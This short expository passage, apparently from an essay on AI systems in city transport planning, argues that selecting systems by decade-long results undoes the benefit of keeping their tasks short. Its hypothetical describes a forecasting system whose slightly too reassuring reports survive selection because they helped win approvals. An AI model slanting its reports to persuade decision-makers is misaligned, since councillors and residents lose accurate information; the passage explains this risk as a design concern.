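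A city can also undo the separation by the way it improves its systems. Suppose it keeps the drawing and forecasting systems that were used on successful tram lines and replaces the others. Each system still does short tasks, but the city now selects them for results that depend on how residents and councillors reacted over ten years. A forecasting system that wrote slightly too reassuring reports might survive this selection because the reports helped get lines approved, even if nobody had asked it to persuade anyone.
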